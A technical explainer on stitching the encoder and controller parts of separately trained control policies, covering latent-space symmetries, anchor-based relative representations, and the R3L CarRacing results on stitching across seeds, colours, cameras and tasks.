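# Stitching separately trained control policies: relative representations, latent-space alignment and what they show about shared structure

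## Cutting a policy in two and exchanging the parts

A control policy is a trained network that maps an agent's observations, such as camera images or joint angles, to actions, such as turning a steering wheel or sending commands to a robot's motors. Policy stitching cuts two such networks at an intermediate layer and joins the front of one to the back of the other.

Stitching could reduce training time. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) used a simulated racing game with four visual styles and four versions of the driving task, which makes sixteen pairings. They report that training an agent for every pairing takes 52 hours. Training four agents that together cover every style and task takes 13 hours, and stitching can in principle supply the other twelve. Stitching is also of scientific interest. If the front of one network works with the back of another, the two separately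 trained networks may have learned to represent the world in the same way.

### Two ways to train a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its weights to collect more. The total reward it collects in an episode is its return. Training usually maximises a discounted version, the expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. CarRacing, the game in the R3L experiments, shows a car from above on a randomly generated track. The agent gains reward for progress and loses a little at every step. If the car goes out of bounds, the agent loses 100 points and the episode ends. A competent agent scores a little above 800.

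In behaviour cloning, a person or a scripted controller performs the task, and the network learns, without a reward, to reproduce the demonstrated action for each recorded observation. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) dates the start of robot learning directly from images to actions to the mid-2010s. It names diffusion policies as a key factor in making human demonstrations a workable source of training data. These policies compute an action by starting from a random point and removing noise in steps.

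The difference between behavior cloning and reinforcement learning matters for stitching because two cloned policies can learn from exactly the same recordings, while reinforcement learners gather their own data and so learn from different experience even in identical environments.

### Encoder and controller

Either kind of policy can be written as

action = controller(encoder(observation)).

The encoder turns the observation into an internal vector, and the controller turns that vector into an action. The latent space is the space of possible values for that vector. Maiorca (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that a network can be split at any point in its computation, so the experimenter chooses where to cut. In R3L, Ricciardi and colleagues cut after the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and treated all the later layers as the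 controller.

The two names suggest that the first part handles perception and the second handles decisions. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes the split this way, separating features specific to the observations from decision rules specific to the task. Ordinary training does not enforce this division. The same learning signal adjusts both parts at once, and nothing prevents the encoder from making some of the decisions. Exchanging parts between policies can help show whether a given policy is divided this way.

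### Why equally good policies use different coordinates

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It fixes the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, and in reinforcement learning it also affects which actions the agent tries. Two runs that differ only in seed can reach about the same return but produce quite different vectors for the same image.

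Suppose, for example, that the latent vector has two entries. In run A, the first entry is the car's distance to the left of the centre line and the second is its speed, and controller A steers right in proportion to the first entry. In run B, the first entry is the speed and the second is the distance with its sign reversed, and controller B steers right in proportion to minus the second entry. The two cars drive identically. But if encoder A is connected to controller B, the car steers left wherever it is on the track, and more sharply the faster it goes.

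Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general version for a network of two linear layers. Let the encoder compute W₁x + b₁ from an observation x, and let the controller multiply the result by W₂ and add b₂. Take any invertible matrix g, replace W₁ and b₁ by gW₁ and gb₁, and replace W₂ by W₂g⁻¹. The output becomes

W₂g⁻¹(gW₁x + gb₁) + b₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

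Multiplying an encoder's output by an invertible matrix g, and having the controller first apply the inverse of g, changes every latent vector but leaves the actions the same. Training scores only the actions, so it does little to favor one g over another, and each controller learns to undo whichever coordinates its own encoder happens to use. A controller from another run contains the inverse of a different matrix, which doesn't cancel this encoder's g.

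Real policies are not linear, so far fewer changes of coordinates cancel exactly. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. They showed that the layer after a ReLU can cancel an invertible linear change made before it only if that change reorders the coordinates, multiplies them by positive numbers, or does both. They then joined 32 pairs of small image classifiers, trained from different seeds, using a joining layer that could only reorder and rescale. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about ten percent. An unrestricted linear layer still did clearly better, so separate runs differ by more than the symmetry built into the architecture. The algebra explains why coordinates can differ between two runs, but finding out whether anything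 else differs requires looking at trained networks.

Such comparisons suggest that separately trained networks share structure. Maiorca trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, five times on handwritten digits. When he projected each latent space onto its own directions of greatest variation, the clusters of digits appeared in almost the same arrangement every time. When he used the directions from one run for all five, the other four were badly misaligned. In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) found that distances between digits stayed roughly the same from run to run in an autoencoder with only two latent numbers, although the positions did not. He limits this resemblance to the region of latent space that the data occupy, and it cannot be expected for inputs unlike the training data. These results are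 for image compressors and may not carry over to policies, whose actions determine what they observe next.

### Stitching and its three forms

The technique comes from image recognition. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked whether the differences between separately trained networks are "genuine or just apparent". They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, with those of other networks, and joined the two parts with a trainable layer of linear filters. They called the results "Franken-CNNs".

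The intact AlexNet's top label was wrong for 43 percent of test images. Replacing its early layers with those of another network trained on the same images raised the error to 46 percent when the cut came after the fourth convolutional layer, and to 50 percent after the fifth. Early layers from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects left the error at 43 percent when the cut came after the first layer, but raised it to 65 percent after the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold generic image codes and deeper ones are more specific to the task. For policies, this means that the result of an exchange depends on where the networks are cut.

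Researchers have since moved from comparing networks to building with them. *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, stitches a video generator to a network that estimates camera position, and uses the recovered camera path to move a robot. (Control research also uses "stitching" for chaining skills in time, as when *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (2022) tests whether an agent that has learned to push and to stack can push and then stack. That is a different subject.)

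The forms of stitching differ in what stands between the two parts.

Naive stitching feeds the encoder's vector straight into another policy's controller without translation. When Lenc and Vedaldi did this, the error was above 99 percent. In CarRacing, Ricciardi and colleagues tried it on agents that had the same task and the same green grass and differed only in seed. The original end-to-end policies averaged a return of 829. The naively stitched ones averaged 175, with a standard deviation of 304, so the pairings varied a great deal. On red grass the mean fell from 854 to 43, and on blue grass from 852 to 11. A change of seed alone is therefore enough to ruin the combination, and these results are the baseline for everything else.

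Another form puts a map between the parts and leaves both networks as they are:

action = controller_B(map(encoder_A(observation))).

The map may be a fixed rule, such as the relative representation, which describes each observation by its similarity to a set of reference observations, called anchors. This requires controllers trained on such descriptions. The map can also be fitted after the two networks are trained. Ricciardi and colleagues fit an affine map, a linear transformation followed by a shift, to pairs of anchors that show the same state under two conditions, for example the same bend with green grass and with red. The fit uses the anchors' latent vectors and no reward, and the joined policy then runs without further training. Researchers call such a test zero-shot, even though the map was estimated beforehand.

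The remaining form of stitching, used in the Franken-CNNs, trains the joining layer on the task itself while both networks stay frozen. According to Maiorca's review of the literature, a single linear or affine layer is often enough to join networks of the same architecture, whether they differ in random initialisation or one had supervised training and the other self-supervised.

A fitted map and a trained layer can have the same mathematical form and still be evidence for different things, because the map is fitted to make the vectors match, while the layer is trained to make the output right, whether or not the vectors match. In a related experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi learned maps to compensate for turning images upside down. From the third convolutional layer on, the maps trained on the task gave far fewer classification errors, while the maps fitted to the features reproduced the features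 more closely.

### What can differ between the two source policies

A successful exchange is weaker evidence of shared structure when the two source policies already had more in common. Policies that differ only in random seed are the mildest test, because they share the same observations, task and best possible behaviour.

R3L next changes the grass from green to red or blue. Every green frame has a red counterpart with the car in the same place, so both encoders receive the same information but must extract it from different pixels. The latent spaces then have to correspond across inputs as well as across seeds.

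Moving the camera changes what information the image contains. R3L's far view shows bends that the near view cuts off, but the car covers fewer pixels, so its exact position is harder to read. Recolouring cannot turn one view into the other. On a robot, the views can differ even more, since a camera on the wrist and a camera on a stand may each miss objects that the other shows.

When the task changes, the two policies may need different information from the same image. R3L's "slow" variant drops the small penalty per step and subtracts 100 points when the speed passes 35. A controller for that task depends on a precise reading of speed, which training for ordinary driving puts less pressure on an encoder to preserve. The agents also visit different states. But the "scrambled" variant only shuffles the order of the commands and "no idle" removes one of them, and a controller can adapt to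 either change without needing anything new from the encoder.

The hardest case is a change of embodiment, meaning the robot's joints, links, sensors and actuators. Even when two robots accept the same commands for moving the hand, as in the experiments of *UniLatent* (2026), their camera images differ because a different arm is in view. *Cloak* (2026) trains a policy on one gripper, tests it on three other embodiments and calls some loss of performance inevitable. Hiding the gripper from the wrist camera limited that loss, whereas a rival method that aligned the robots' actions but left the wrist view unchanged degraded substantially. Actions are also hard to transfer. *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) explains that the same tool movement requires a different joint solution on each robot, and that some targets lie beyond another robot's reach. The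 experimenter also has to decide which postures of the two arms count as the same state before fitting anything, because the match is no longer obvious.

This order reflects how much the source policies share, and measured scores need not follow it. Differences between the policies also accumulate across levels. In R3L, each part has its own seed, so a stitch from red grass to green also joins parts trained with different seeds.

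### Does a working combination show shared structure?

Maiorca holds that separately trained networks share geometric structure despite their incompatible coordinates. If he is right, a stitched agent should drive well, but it could also drive well for other reasons. The joining layer may be flexible enough to create compatibility that the networks lacked. Or the controller may use so little information from the latent vector, perhaps only whether the road bends left or right, that many quite different representations would work.

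A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because it may show only that the two networks use different coordinates. The networks that Lenc and Vedaldi could not join directly worked almost as well as the original with a linear layer between them. Researchers dispute how much a successful stitch proves, even for image classifiers, where *Model Stitching* (2023) found that a layer of one network could stand in for every earlier layer of another. For policies, then, the useful questions are how simple a map can join two of them and how different the two can be before that map stops working.

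## Describing a state by its similarity to reference states

Naive stitching fails because the controller receives raw coordinates from an encoder it wasn't trained with. With a relative representation, the controller receives only the state's similarities to reference states, called anchors. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for image, text and graph networks.

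The experimenter picks k anchors from the training data, puts them in a fixed order, and passes them through the same encoder E as every other observation. The similarity between two latent vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The relative representation of an observation x is the list of its similarities to all the anchors:

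r(x) = ( cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₖ)) ).

The controller takes this list as its input, both in training and afterwards. To stitch two policies, the experimenter runs encoder A on the anchors and on the current observation, computes the list r_A, and gives it to the other controller:

action = controller_B(r_A(observation)).

The encoder and controller therefore need no fitted mapping between them. The list of similarities has k entries regardless of the encoder's output size, so encoders with different output sizes can feed the same controller. Maiorca notes that anchors are also practical for combining many networks, because each encoder needs only its own anchor vectors. The number of conversions then grows linearly with the number of networks, whereas translating between every pair requires a number that grows quadratically.

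### An example in two dimensions

Suppose encoder A outputs two latent numbers. It maps two anchors to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a state to (3, 4). The state's vector has length 5, so its similarity is 3/5 to the first anchor and 4/5 to the second. The state's relative representation is therefore (0.6, 0.8).

Encoder B comes from another run and produces the same arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. The anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and the state is at (−8, 6), with length 10. The similarities are 12/20 and 16/20, which again gives (0.6, 0.8), so a controller that takes the relative representation receives the same input from both encoders. If it steered by the first raw coordinate instead, it would receive 3 from encoder A and −8 from encoder B, and would turn the wrong way.

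Encoder C keeps A's orientation but stretches the first axis by a factor of two. This puts the anchors at (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the state at (6, 4), so the state's similarities to the anchors are about (0.83, 0.55). These no longer match A's, even though C holds the same information as A and a controller trained with C could drive just as well.

### What cosine similarity ignores and what it loses

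The only invertible linear maps that preserve cosine similarity are rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and their combinations. If an invertible matrix g turns each vector u into gu, the dot product u · v becomes uᵀgᵀgv. When gᵀg is a multiple of the identity matrix, the dot product and the product of the two lengths change by the same factor, which cancels. Only these maps meet that condition. For encoder C, gᵀg has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so it is not a multiple of the identity, and angles change.

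Training can also produce differences between encoders that cosine similarity does not ignore. Godfrey and colleagues showed that the layer after a ReLU can cancel a separate positive rescaling of each coordinate, but this rescaling can change the cosine similarities between states. Two policies could therefore differ only by a rescaling that the next layer cancels exactly and still have different relative representations, so a mismatch doesn't prove that their encoders learned different things.

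Shifts also break the match. If 2 is added to the first coordinate of all of A's vectors, including the anchors, then (0.6, 0.8) becomes about (0.78, 0.98). Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation layers common in neural networks to keep latent vectors centred. Nonlinear warping is harder to correct because it changes angles by different amounts in different parts of the space, and centring can't undo it.

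The representation also discards the length of each latent vector. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). If a frozen encoder recorded the car's position in the vector's direction and its speed in the length, a controller working from similarities could not recover the speed. Losing the length should matter less when the encoder and controller train together, because training then favours encoders that put what the controller needs into the direction.

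### The first stitching results

The method assumes that the angles between inputs' representations stay the same from one separately trained network to another. In the first version of the paper, from September 2022, Moschella and colleagues assumed instead that distances stay the same. Shifting all the representations preserves distances but changes cosines, and scaling them uniformly does the reverse. The final version's assumption about angles fits the method's use of cosine similarity better.

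Moschella and colleagues first tested relative representations on FastText and Word2Vec, two published sets of word vectors trained on different text. The raw vectors for the same word were essentially unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. Converting them with 300 anchor words raised the average to 0.86. The broad arrangement of the vocabulary carried over better than its fine detail. When the researchers listed each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two converted spaces, about five or six were the same, and these shared words made up 34 to 39 percent of all the words on either list.

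The stitching experiments began with autoencoders, trained from five seeds on each of four image datasets. Exchanging encoders and decoders between ordinary autoencoders raised the mean squared reconstruction error from 1.58 to 100.56 (in thousandths). With relative representations, it rose from 2.78 to 8.16. The paper describes the stitched error as up to two orders of magnitude lower than without relative representations, while Maiorca later put the improvement at 5 to 35 times. Stitched images were wrong without relative representations but recognisable with them. But the exchange still roughly tripled the error, and even before it, the autoencoders with relative representations had a higher error than ordinary ones.

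A second experiment used four pretrained image encoders and trained a classifier on the frozen output of each. On a task with 20 categories, a classifier trained with a vision transformer had an F1 score, which penalises both false labels and missed ones, of 91.94 out of 100 with its own encoder. With an encoder of a related but different architecture it scored 81.42, against 6.21 for naive stitching. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the same swap lowered the score from 78.86 to 44.72. That was still far better than naive stitching, which scored 0.07, but the loss was much larger than with 20 categories. Approximate agreement between encoders may be enough for coarse distinctions but not for fine ones, which would be a concern for controllers that steer by small differences in position.

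Shared geometry may also depend on how well the networks perform. Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks to classify scientific papers in Cora, a citation graph, and compared each with one good reference network. More accurate networks tended to have relative representations closer to the reference network's. If policies behave the same way, stitching two poorly trained agents may fail because neither has learned a good representation.

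### How many anchors, and which ones

The number of anchors limits how much information about the state the controller receives. If the only anchor in the example were (1, 0), the states (3, 4) and (3, −4) would both have a similarity of 0.6. If the second coordinate were the car's offset from the centre line, the controller would receive the same input whether the car was to the left or the right of the line.

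In general, let Â be the matrix whose rows are the anchors' latent vectors, each scaled to length one, and let x̂ be the observation's vector scaled the same way. Then

r(x) = Â x̂.

A latent space with d dimensions needs d linearly independent anchors for r(x) to determine x̂ completely. With fewer, r(x) does not fix the part of x̂ outside their span. With d such anchors, if two encoders gave identical r(x) for every observation, including the anchors, their latent vectors would differ only by one orthogonal map and by the length of each vector. In practice, the r(x) values from separately trained encoders match only approximately.

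In *From Bricks to Bridges*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) varied the number of anchors while stitching two image models with 768 latent dimensions each. With cosine similarity, accuracy rose from 5 percent with 2 anchors to 59 percent with 100, 72 percent with 300 and 80 percent with 1,280, with no further gain at 2,000. The levelling-off above 768 anchors is expected from the algebra, although real data rarely fill every latent dimension evenly.

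Among the four image encoders, stitching also worked worst on the 20-category task with RexNet, the only one with more latent numbers than anchors. The classifier trained on RexNet scored 80 with its own encoder and between 53 and 60 with the others, whereas stitched combinations using the other three classifiers scored between 75 and 85. Moschella and colleagues took this as a sign that the number of anchors matters. But RexNet was also the only one of the four encoders outside the vision-transformer family, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

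Performance rose steadily with the number of anchors when the encoder was frozen, but not when the encoder trained together with the classifier on the citation graph, where some runs collapsed. Policies also usually train the encoder together with the rest of the network. As the encoder changes, its anchor vectors move too, which is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where the data also keep changing. In end-to-end training, Moschella and colleagues blocked the training signal from passing through the anchors, which they say makes optimisation smoother.

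Anchors also need to be spread out. Two anchors that point in almost the same direction have almost the same similarity to any given state, and a slight mismatch between encoders can obscure the small difference. For classification, Moschella and colleagues advise drawing anchors from every class. For a driving policy, that would mean using frames from straights, left and right bends, and the edges of the road, at a range of speeds.

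On the word vectors, choosing reference words that were far apart, or near the centres of clusters, gave about the same agreement as choosing them at random. Using the 1,000 most frequent words, after skipping the first 400, did worse, and the overlap between neighbour lists fell from 34 to 27 percent in one direction. The main experiments used random choice, which needs no extra computation.

Two encoders that take different kinds of input can't share anchors, so they need paired ones. Moschella and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative English product reviews. It scored 90 with its English encoder. With machine-translated reviews as the paired anchors, it scored 83 with a Spanish encoder, against 44 for naive stitching, and 66 with a Japanese encoder, against 49. When matching Wikipedia sentences replaced the translated reviews, the Spanish score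 was still 79, so the anchors don't have to come from the task as long as both encoders can represent them.

The order of the anchors matters as much as their pairing. If the third anchor is a left bend for one encoder and a right bend for the other, the third entry has a different meaning for each controller, no matter how similar the latent spaces are.

### Other measures of similarity

Similarity to the anchors can also be measured by Euclidean distance, which stays the same when the latent space is shifted but changes when it is scaled. In the example, encoder B doubles the distance from the state to each anchor. Cannistraci and colleagues compared four measures, including Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate, and Chebyshev distance, which takes only the largest. The table lists the changes to the latent space that leave each measure unaffected.

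| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Shift | Reordering of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Euclidean distance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manhattan distance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chebyshev distance | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the four withstands uneven stretching, so none would rescue encoder C.

To find out which similarity measure suits trained networks, Cannistraci and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder from five seeds each and tested how well the relative representations agreed across seeds. The best measure depended on the architecture and the dataset. They concluded that angle-preserving changes may not be the main difference between runs, contrary to what Moschella and colleagues had assumed. So even changing the seed has no single geometric effect that an experimenter could correct for in advance.

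They therefore used all four measures at once. Each measure produces a list of similarities, which passes through its own small network (a normalisation layer, a linear layer and a tanh function). The classifier receives the sum of the outputs. These networks are trained with the classifier and then frozen, so stitching is still zero-shot.

The gain was largest on Cora, the citation graph, where accuracy after stitching across seeds rose from 53 percent with cosine similarity to 77 percent with the combination. Cannistraci and colleagues also report a stitching index, the stitched accuracy divided by that of the intact network, and the combination scored 1.00. Chebyshev distance alone also scored 1.00, but with an accuracy of 12 percent, which is roughly chance for seven categories. A network that already performs at chance has no accuracy to lose when stitched, so the index should be reported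 with the raw accuracy. The same is true of stitched agents whose return is given only as a share of the original's.

On images, the combination usually matched or slightly beat the best single measure. It did less well on text. With linear classifiers and the multilingual encoder XLM-R, Manhattan distance alone reached 32 percent on a dataset of encyclopedia entries, while the combination reached 21 percent. The combination is useful when nobody knows which measure will work, but it can perform worse than a good measure used alone.

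One of their tests, which joined RexNet to a vision transformer's classifier, suggests why. Cosine similarity alone gave 50 percent accuracy, combining the four measures gave 45 percent, and another version that weighted them with an attention layer gave only 17 percent. Training just that attention layer on the task after stitching raised accuracy to 75 percent, though the result was then no longer zero-shot. The trained layer gave less weight to Chebyshev distance, the weakest measure in most of the tests. The four lists apparently contained much of the information needed, but it had been badly weighted.

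A different approach is to tolerate small distortions by grouping nearby vectors into clusters before computing similarities, as Moschella and colleagues did with word vectors. On their measure of the difference between FastText and Word2Vec, where lower is better, they report 3.30 for the raw vectors, 1.24 for relative representations and 1.02 with the coarsest clusters. They did not establish how much useful detail the clustering removes. For a controller the loss could be serious, because it would steer the same way from any two positions of the car that fall into the same cluster.

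Geodesic distance, a more ambitious alternative, is the length of the shortest path along the curved surface on which the data lie, rather than of a straight line through the latent space. If a second network bends that surface without stretching it, straight-line distances change but geodesic distances do not, so this measure could handle some of the nonlinear warping that the other four cannot. Cannistraci and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic surfaces and left latent spaces of more than three dimensions to future work.

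Their definition also presents a difficulty for policies. It takes a function g that turns a latent vector z back into data, computes the matrix J of its derivatives at z, and measures small steps in latent space with

G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z).

A step in latent space counts as long if it changes the reconstructed data a lot. Measuring length this way requires a decoder, which an autoencoder already has. An ordinary policy turns latent vectors only into actions, so an experimenter would first have to train a decoder for it or find another way to measure distances along the latent surface.

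## Driving and Atari agents trained on relative representations

The experiments with images and text used fixed datasets, from which an experimenter can draw anchors. A reinforcement learner has no dataset before training, and its encoder changes throughout training, which moves the anchors' latent vectors. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Zero-Shot Stitching in Reinforcement Learning using Relative Representations* and tested the method on CarRacing and three Atari games. They first presented the work at a workshop in 2023, and in their February 2025 revision they called the method R3L, for Relative Representations for Reinforcement Learning.

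### Building and training the agents

Ricciardi and colleagues split each network at the flatten layer, which follows the convolutional layers and rearranges their grid of outputs into one long vector. This vector keeps the rough layout of the image, so part of any agreement between two encoders may come from their shared architecture rather than from training.

A single frame shows where a car or a ball is but not how it is moving, so the agents receive a short stack of recent frames. R3L computes each frame's similarities to the anchors separately and then stacks the resulting lists for the controller, so each anchor can be a single frame. There are as many anchors as latent dimensions, which is just enough if no anchor is redundant. But frames from the same drive can look much alike, so some randomly chosen anchors may nearly duplicate others.

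The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent acts for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected (the action's advantage, A), and makes the better actions more likely. To keep the agent from overreacting to one batch of experience, PPO limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

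min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Once a good action has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, making it more likely still gains nothing. The agent then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. Nothing in this objective rewards an encoder for matching another agent's.

Each CarRacing agent trained for 5 million steps with the default settings of CleanRL, a public library of reinforcement learning code. It chose among five commands: steer left, steer right, accelerate, brake and do nothing. Ricciardi and colleagues trained four agents for every variation of the game, each with a different random seed.

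### Making pairs of anchors

Joining an encoder trained on red grass to a controller trained on green grass requires paired anchors, which are frames that show the same scene in both environments. When the environments differ only in colour, recolouring the pixels of recorded frames is enough to create these pairs.

The other way is to replay a drive. Ricciardi and colleagues let a trained agent drive for several episodes in one version of the game and saved its commands. They issued the same commands in the other version, starting from the same seed. CarRacing is deterministic, so the track and the car's movements are the same whatever the colour of the grass or the position of the camera. They then picked time steps at random and took the matching frames from both recordings.

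Replay can also pair the near and far cameras, which recolouring can't do. An experimenter can add a new visual style later by replaying the stored commands in it and training a new agent on the resulting anchors, without changing the existing agents. But replay requires a deterministic environment, because if the same commands could lead to different positions, the paired observations might no longer match. Maiorca leaves other ways of matching observations to future work.

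The anchors also depend on which agent drives during recording. A competent agent rarely slides or leaves the road, so its recordings may contain few such frames. A badly stitched agent is likely to end up in those states, which the anchors describe least well.

### Keeping the anchors steady

During training, the controller's input for a given frame shifts for two reasons, because the frame's own vector moves and because the anchors' vectors do. R3L reduces this drift by comparing frames with a running average of the anchor vectors. Maiorca gives the rule as

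Āₖ = α Āₖ₋₁ + (1 − α) Aₖ,

where Aₖ contains the anchor vectors that the encoder produces at training step k, Āₖ is the running average, and α is 0.999. Each update keeps 99.9 percent of the old average. After about 1,000 updates, the weight of an old value has fallen to 37 percent.

The February 2025 revision of R3L gives the weights the other way round, with 0.999 on the new anchor vectors. That rule would replace the average almost completely at every update, so it would not steady the anchors as intended. Maiorca co-wrote R3L and his version does steady them, so the revision's formula is probably a misprint.

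The choice of α supports the same conclusion. Maiorca reports that the team compared values of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 and selected 0.999. This value gives the heaviest averaging of the five under his rule but almost none under the printed rule, in which case the comparison would suggest that averaging was unnecessary. He adds that training at 0.999 was as stable as training without relative representations, but gives no scores for the other values. The 2024 text of the paper doesn't describe a moving average, yet its stitching scores are nearly the same as those in Maiorca's thesis. It is therefore unclear how much R3L's results depend on the averaging. The released code should show which rule the agents used.

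### What relative training costs an intact agent

Before stitching, Ricciardi and colleagues compared intact agents trained with and without relative representations. On green grass, agents scored 832 with them and 829 without. Relative representations lowered the mean score from 854 to 797 on red grass, from 852 to 811 on blue grass, and from 872 to 820 with the far camera. Shuffling the commands or removing the idle command made little difference to the comparison.

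On the slow task, which penalises speeding, training on relative representations lowered the mean score by more than a third, from 996 to 624, before any stitching. Scores on this task can't be compared directly with those on the other tasks, because it has no per-step penalty and gives the agent 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 to complete the track.

Ricciardi and colleagues also replayed one drive on green and red grass and compared the representations of about 800 frames from each. The raw latent vectors had low similarity even when two frames differed only in the colour of the grass. The relative representations were similar for these matching frames and for frames from different places where the road had a similar shape. This was a visual comparison of a single episode for one pair of colours, so the driving scores are stronger evidence.

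### Stitching across seeds and colours

Each combination of a visual style and a task used four encoders, four controllers and ten tracks, which makes 160 runs. When the encoder and controller came from the same variation, Ricciardi and colleagues excluded the pairs that had trained together, leaving 120 runs. The runs in each average are not independent, because they reuse the same four encoders and four controllers.

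The table shows mean returns with R3L. The last column gives the score of an intact R3L agent trained on the controller's own variation.

| Controller trained on | Green encoder | Red encoder | Blue encoder | Far-camera encoder | Intact agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 781 | 810 | 791 | 527 | 832 |
| Red | 787 | 776 | 793 | 605 | 797 |
| Blue | 794 | 803 | 805 | 592 | 811 |
| Slow | 268 | 476 | 564 | 303 | 624 |
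| Scrambled | 781 | 790 | 804 | 594 | 874 |
| No idle | 824 | 817 | 828 | 673 | 862 |

With R3L, a green encoder joined to a green controller from another seed scored 781, compared with 175 for naive stitching. Across all nine combinations of green, red and blue, R3L averaged between 776 and 810, while naive stitching averaged between −4 and 175. R3L agents also varied less from run to run. The standard deviation for the green pair fell from 304 to 108.

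Changing the colour as well as the seed did not lower scores further. The three same-colour combinations average about 787 and the six cross-colour ones about 796, both slightly below the intact R3L agents' average of 813 for these three colours. If encoders for different colours had arranged the states differently, the cross-colour combinations should have done worse. However, colour is a mild change, because each frame still contains the same shapes in the same places and the anchors match exactly.

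The cross-colour combinations show that the components are compatible but don't produce a new ability, since an intact agent already exists for each colour. The more useful combinations pair an encoder for red or blue grass with a controller that learned its task on green grass, a pairing of colour and task on which no agent had trained. With the scrambled commands, they scored 790 on red and 804 on blue. Without the idle command, they scored 817 and 828. Neither task requires new information from the encoder.

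### The far camera and the slow task

Outside the slow task, encoders trained with the far camera did worse than the others with every controller. They averaged between 527 and 673, while intact far-camera R3L agents averaged 820, which shows that the far view provides enough information to drive well. A likelier cause of the low scores is that changing the camera alters the similarities between states. Two stretches of road can look alike up close but different from farther away, where a bend comes into view. The same state would then have different similarities to the anchors in the two views, even if the anchors were perfectly matched.

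The experiment can't fully isolate this effect, because none of the controllers came from a far-camera agent. Joining far-camera encoders to far-camera controllers from other seeds would have shown whether far-camera agents are compatible with one another. The stitched agents still did far better than naive stitching, whose average scores ranged from 2 to 152 with these encoders and the three colour controllers.

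Controllers for the slow task averaged only 268 to 564. The score was lowest with the green encoder, even though the slow controllers had trained on green grass, so a change in appearance can't explain the failure. Stitching doesn't account for all of it either, because the intact agents scored only 624. For the red and blue encoders, the standard deviations were 430 and 440, almost as large as the means, which suggests that some runs went well and others failed badly. For the green encoder, the 2024 paper gives a standard deviation of 414 and Maiorca's thesis gives 14. The larger figure is closer to the other two, and the smaller one may be missing a digit.

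These scores alone can't separate the effect of the encoders from that of relative training. The encoders had trained on ordinary driving, so they may not have read speed as precisely as the slow task requires. But relative training also weakened the intact slow agents, whose encoders had trained on the slow task itself. In later work, Ricciardi and colleagues avoid relative training by mapping one agent's latent space onto another's.

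### Training on several colours at once

To test whether training one agent on several colours might be a simpler way to cope with new ones, Ricciardi and colleagues changed the grass at random between green, red and yellow after each episode. Maiorca reports that this multicolour agent scored 839 on green and 900 on red, about as well as agents trained on a single colour. On blue grass, which it had never seen, it scored 158. The three stitched combinations that the team tested with multicolour training averaged −67, −59 and 13.

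The two failures have different causes. The result on blue shows that training on three colours did not make the agent ignore colour in general. R3L doesn't solve that problem either, because it reaches its scores on blue grass with an encoder trained on blue grass. The poor stitching scores are less surprising, because varying the colours does not push an encoder towards another agent's coordinates, and naive stitching fails even when both agents have seen the same colour. A more informative test of varied training would combine it with relative representations.

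### Weaker results in an early version

The first published results were less consistent. In his 2024 thesis, Moschella reports preliminary tests from the 2023 workshop paper that used green, red, blue and yellow grass. When the encoder and controller were trained on different colours, relative representations scored between 167 and 870, averaging about 564 over the twelve combinations. Naive stitching scored between 7 and 33.

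Most of the weak combinations involved blue. A green encoder with a blue controller scored 870, but a blue encoder with a green controller scored only 256. If stitching depended only on how well the two latent spaces matched, the two scores should have been closer. The blue controller may have tolerated errors better than the green one.

Moschella describes the loss from stitching as minimal or absent, which is true of several combinations but not of those that fell to 167, 256 or 288. The thesis labels the scores as maximum returns per episode, whereas the later experiments report means, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. A maximum should make an agent look better than a mean would, yet the early results were still worse. In the 2024 paper, all the cross-colour scores among green, red and blue were close to 800. Neither source identifies what caused the improvement.

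### How much training time stitching saves

In his doctoral thesis, *Latent alignment techniques enable modular policies in the context of reinforcement learning*, Ricciardi (2025) presents reduced training time and computation as a practical reason for reusing parts of agents. The February 2025 revision of R3L gives the saving in CarRacing as 88 hours, but training all sixteen pairings takes only 52 hours. Training the four agents that supply the parts takes 13 hours, so the correct saving is 39 hours, or 75 percent, as Maiorca states.

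The saving grows with the number of variations. With ten styles and ten tasks, training every pairing separately requires 100 agents, but ten agents can supply all the parts if each combines a different style with a different task.

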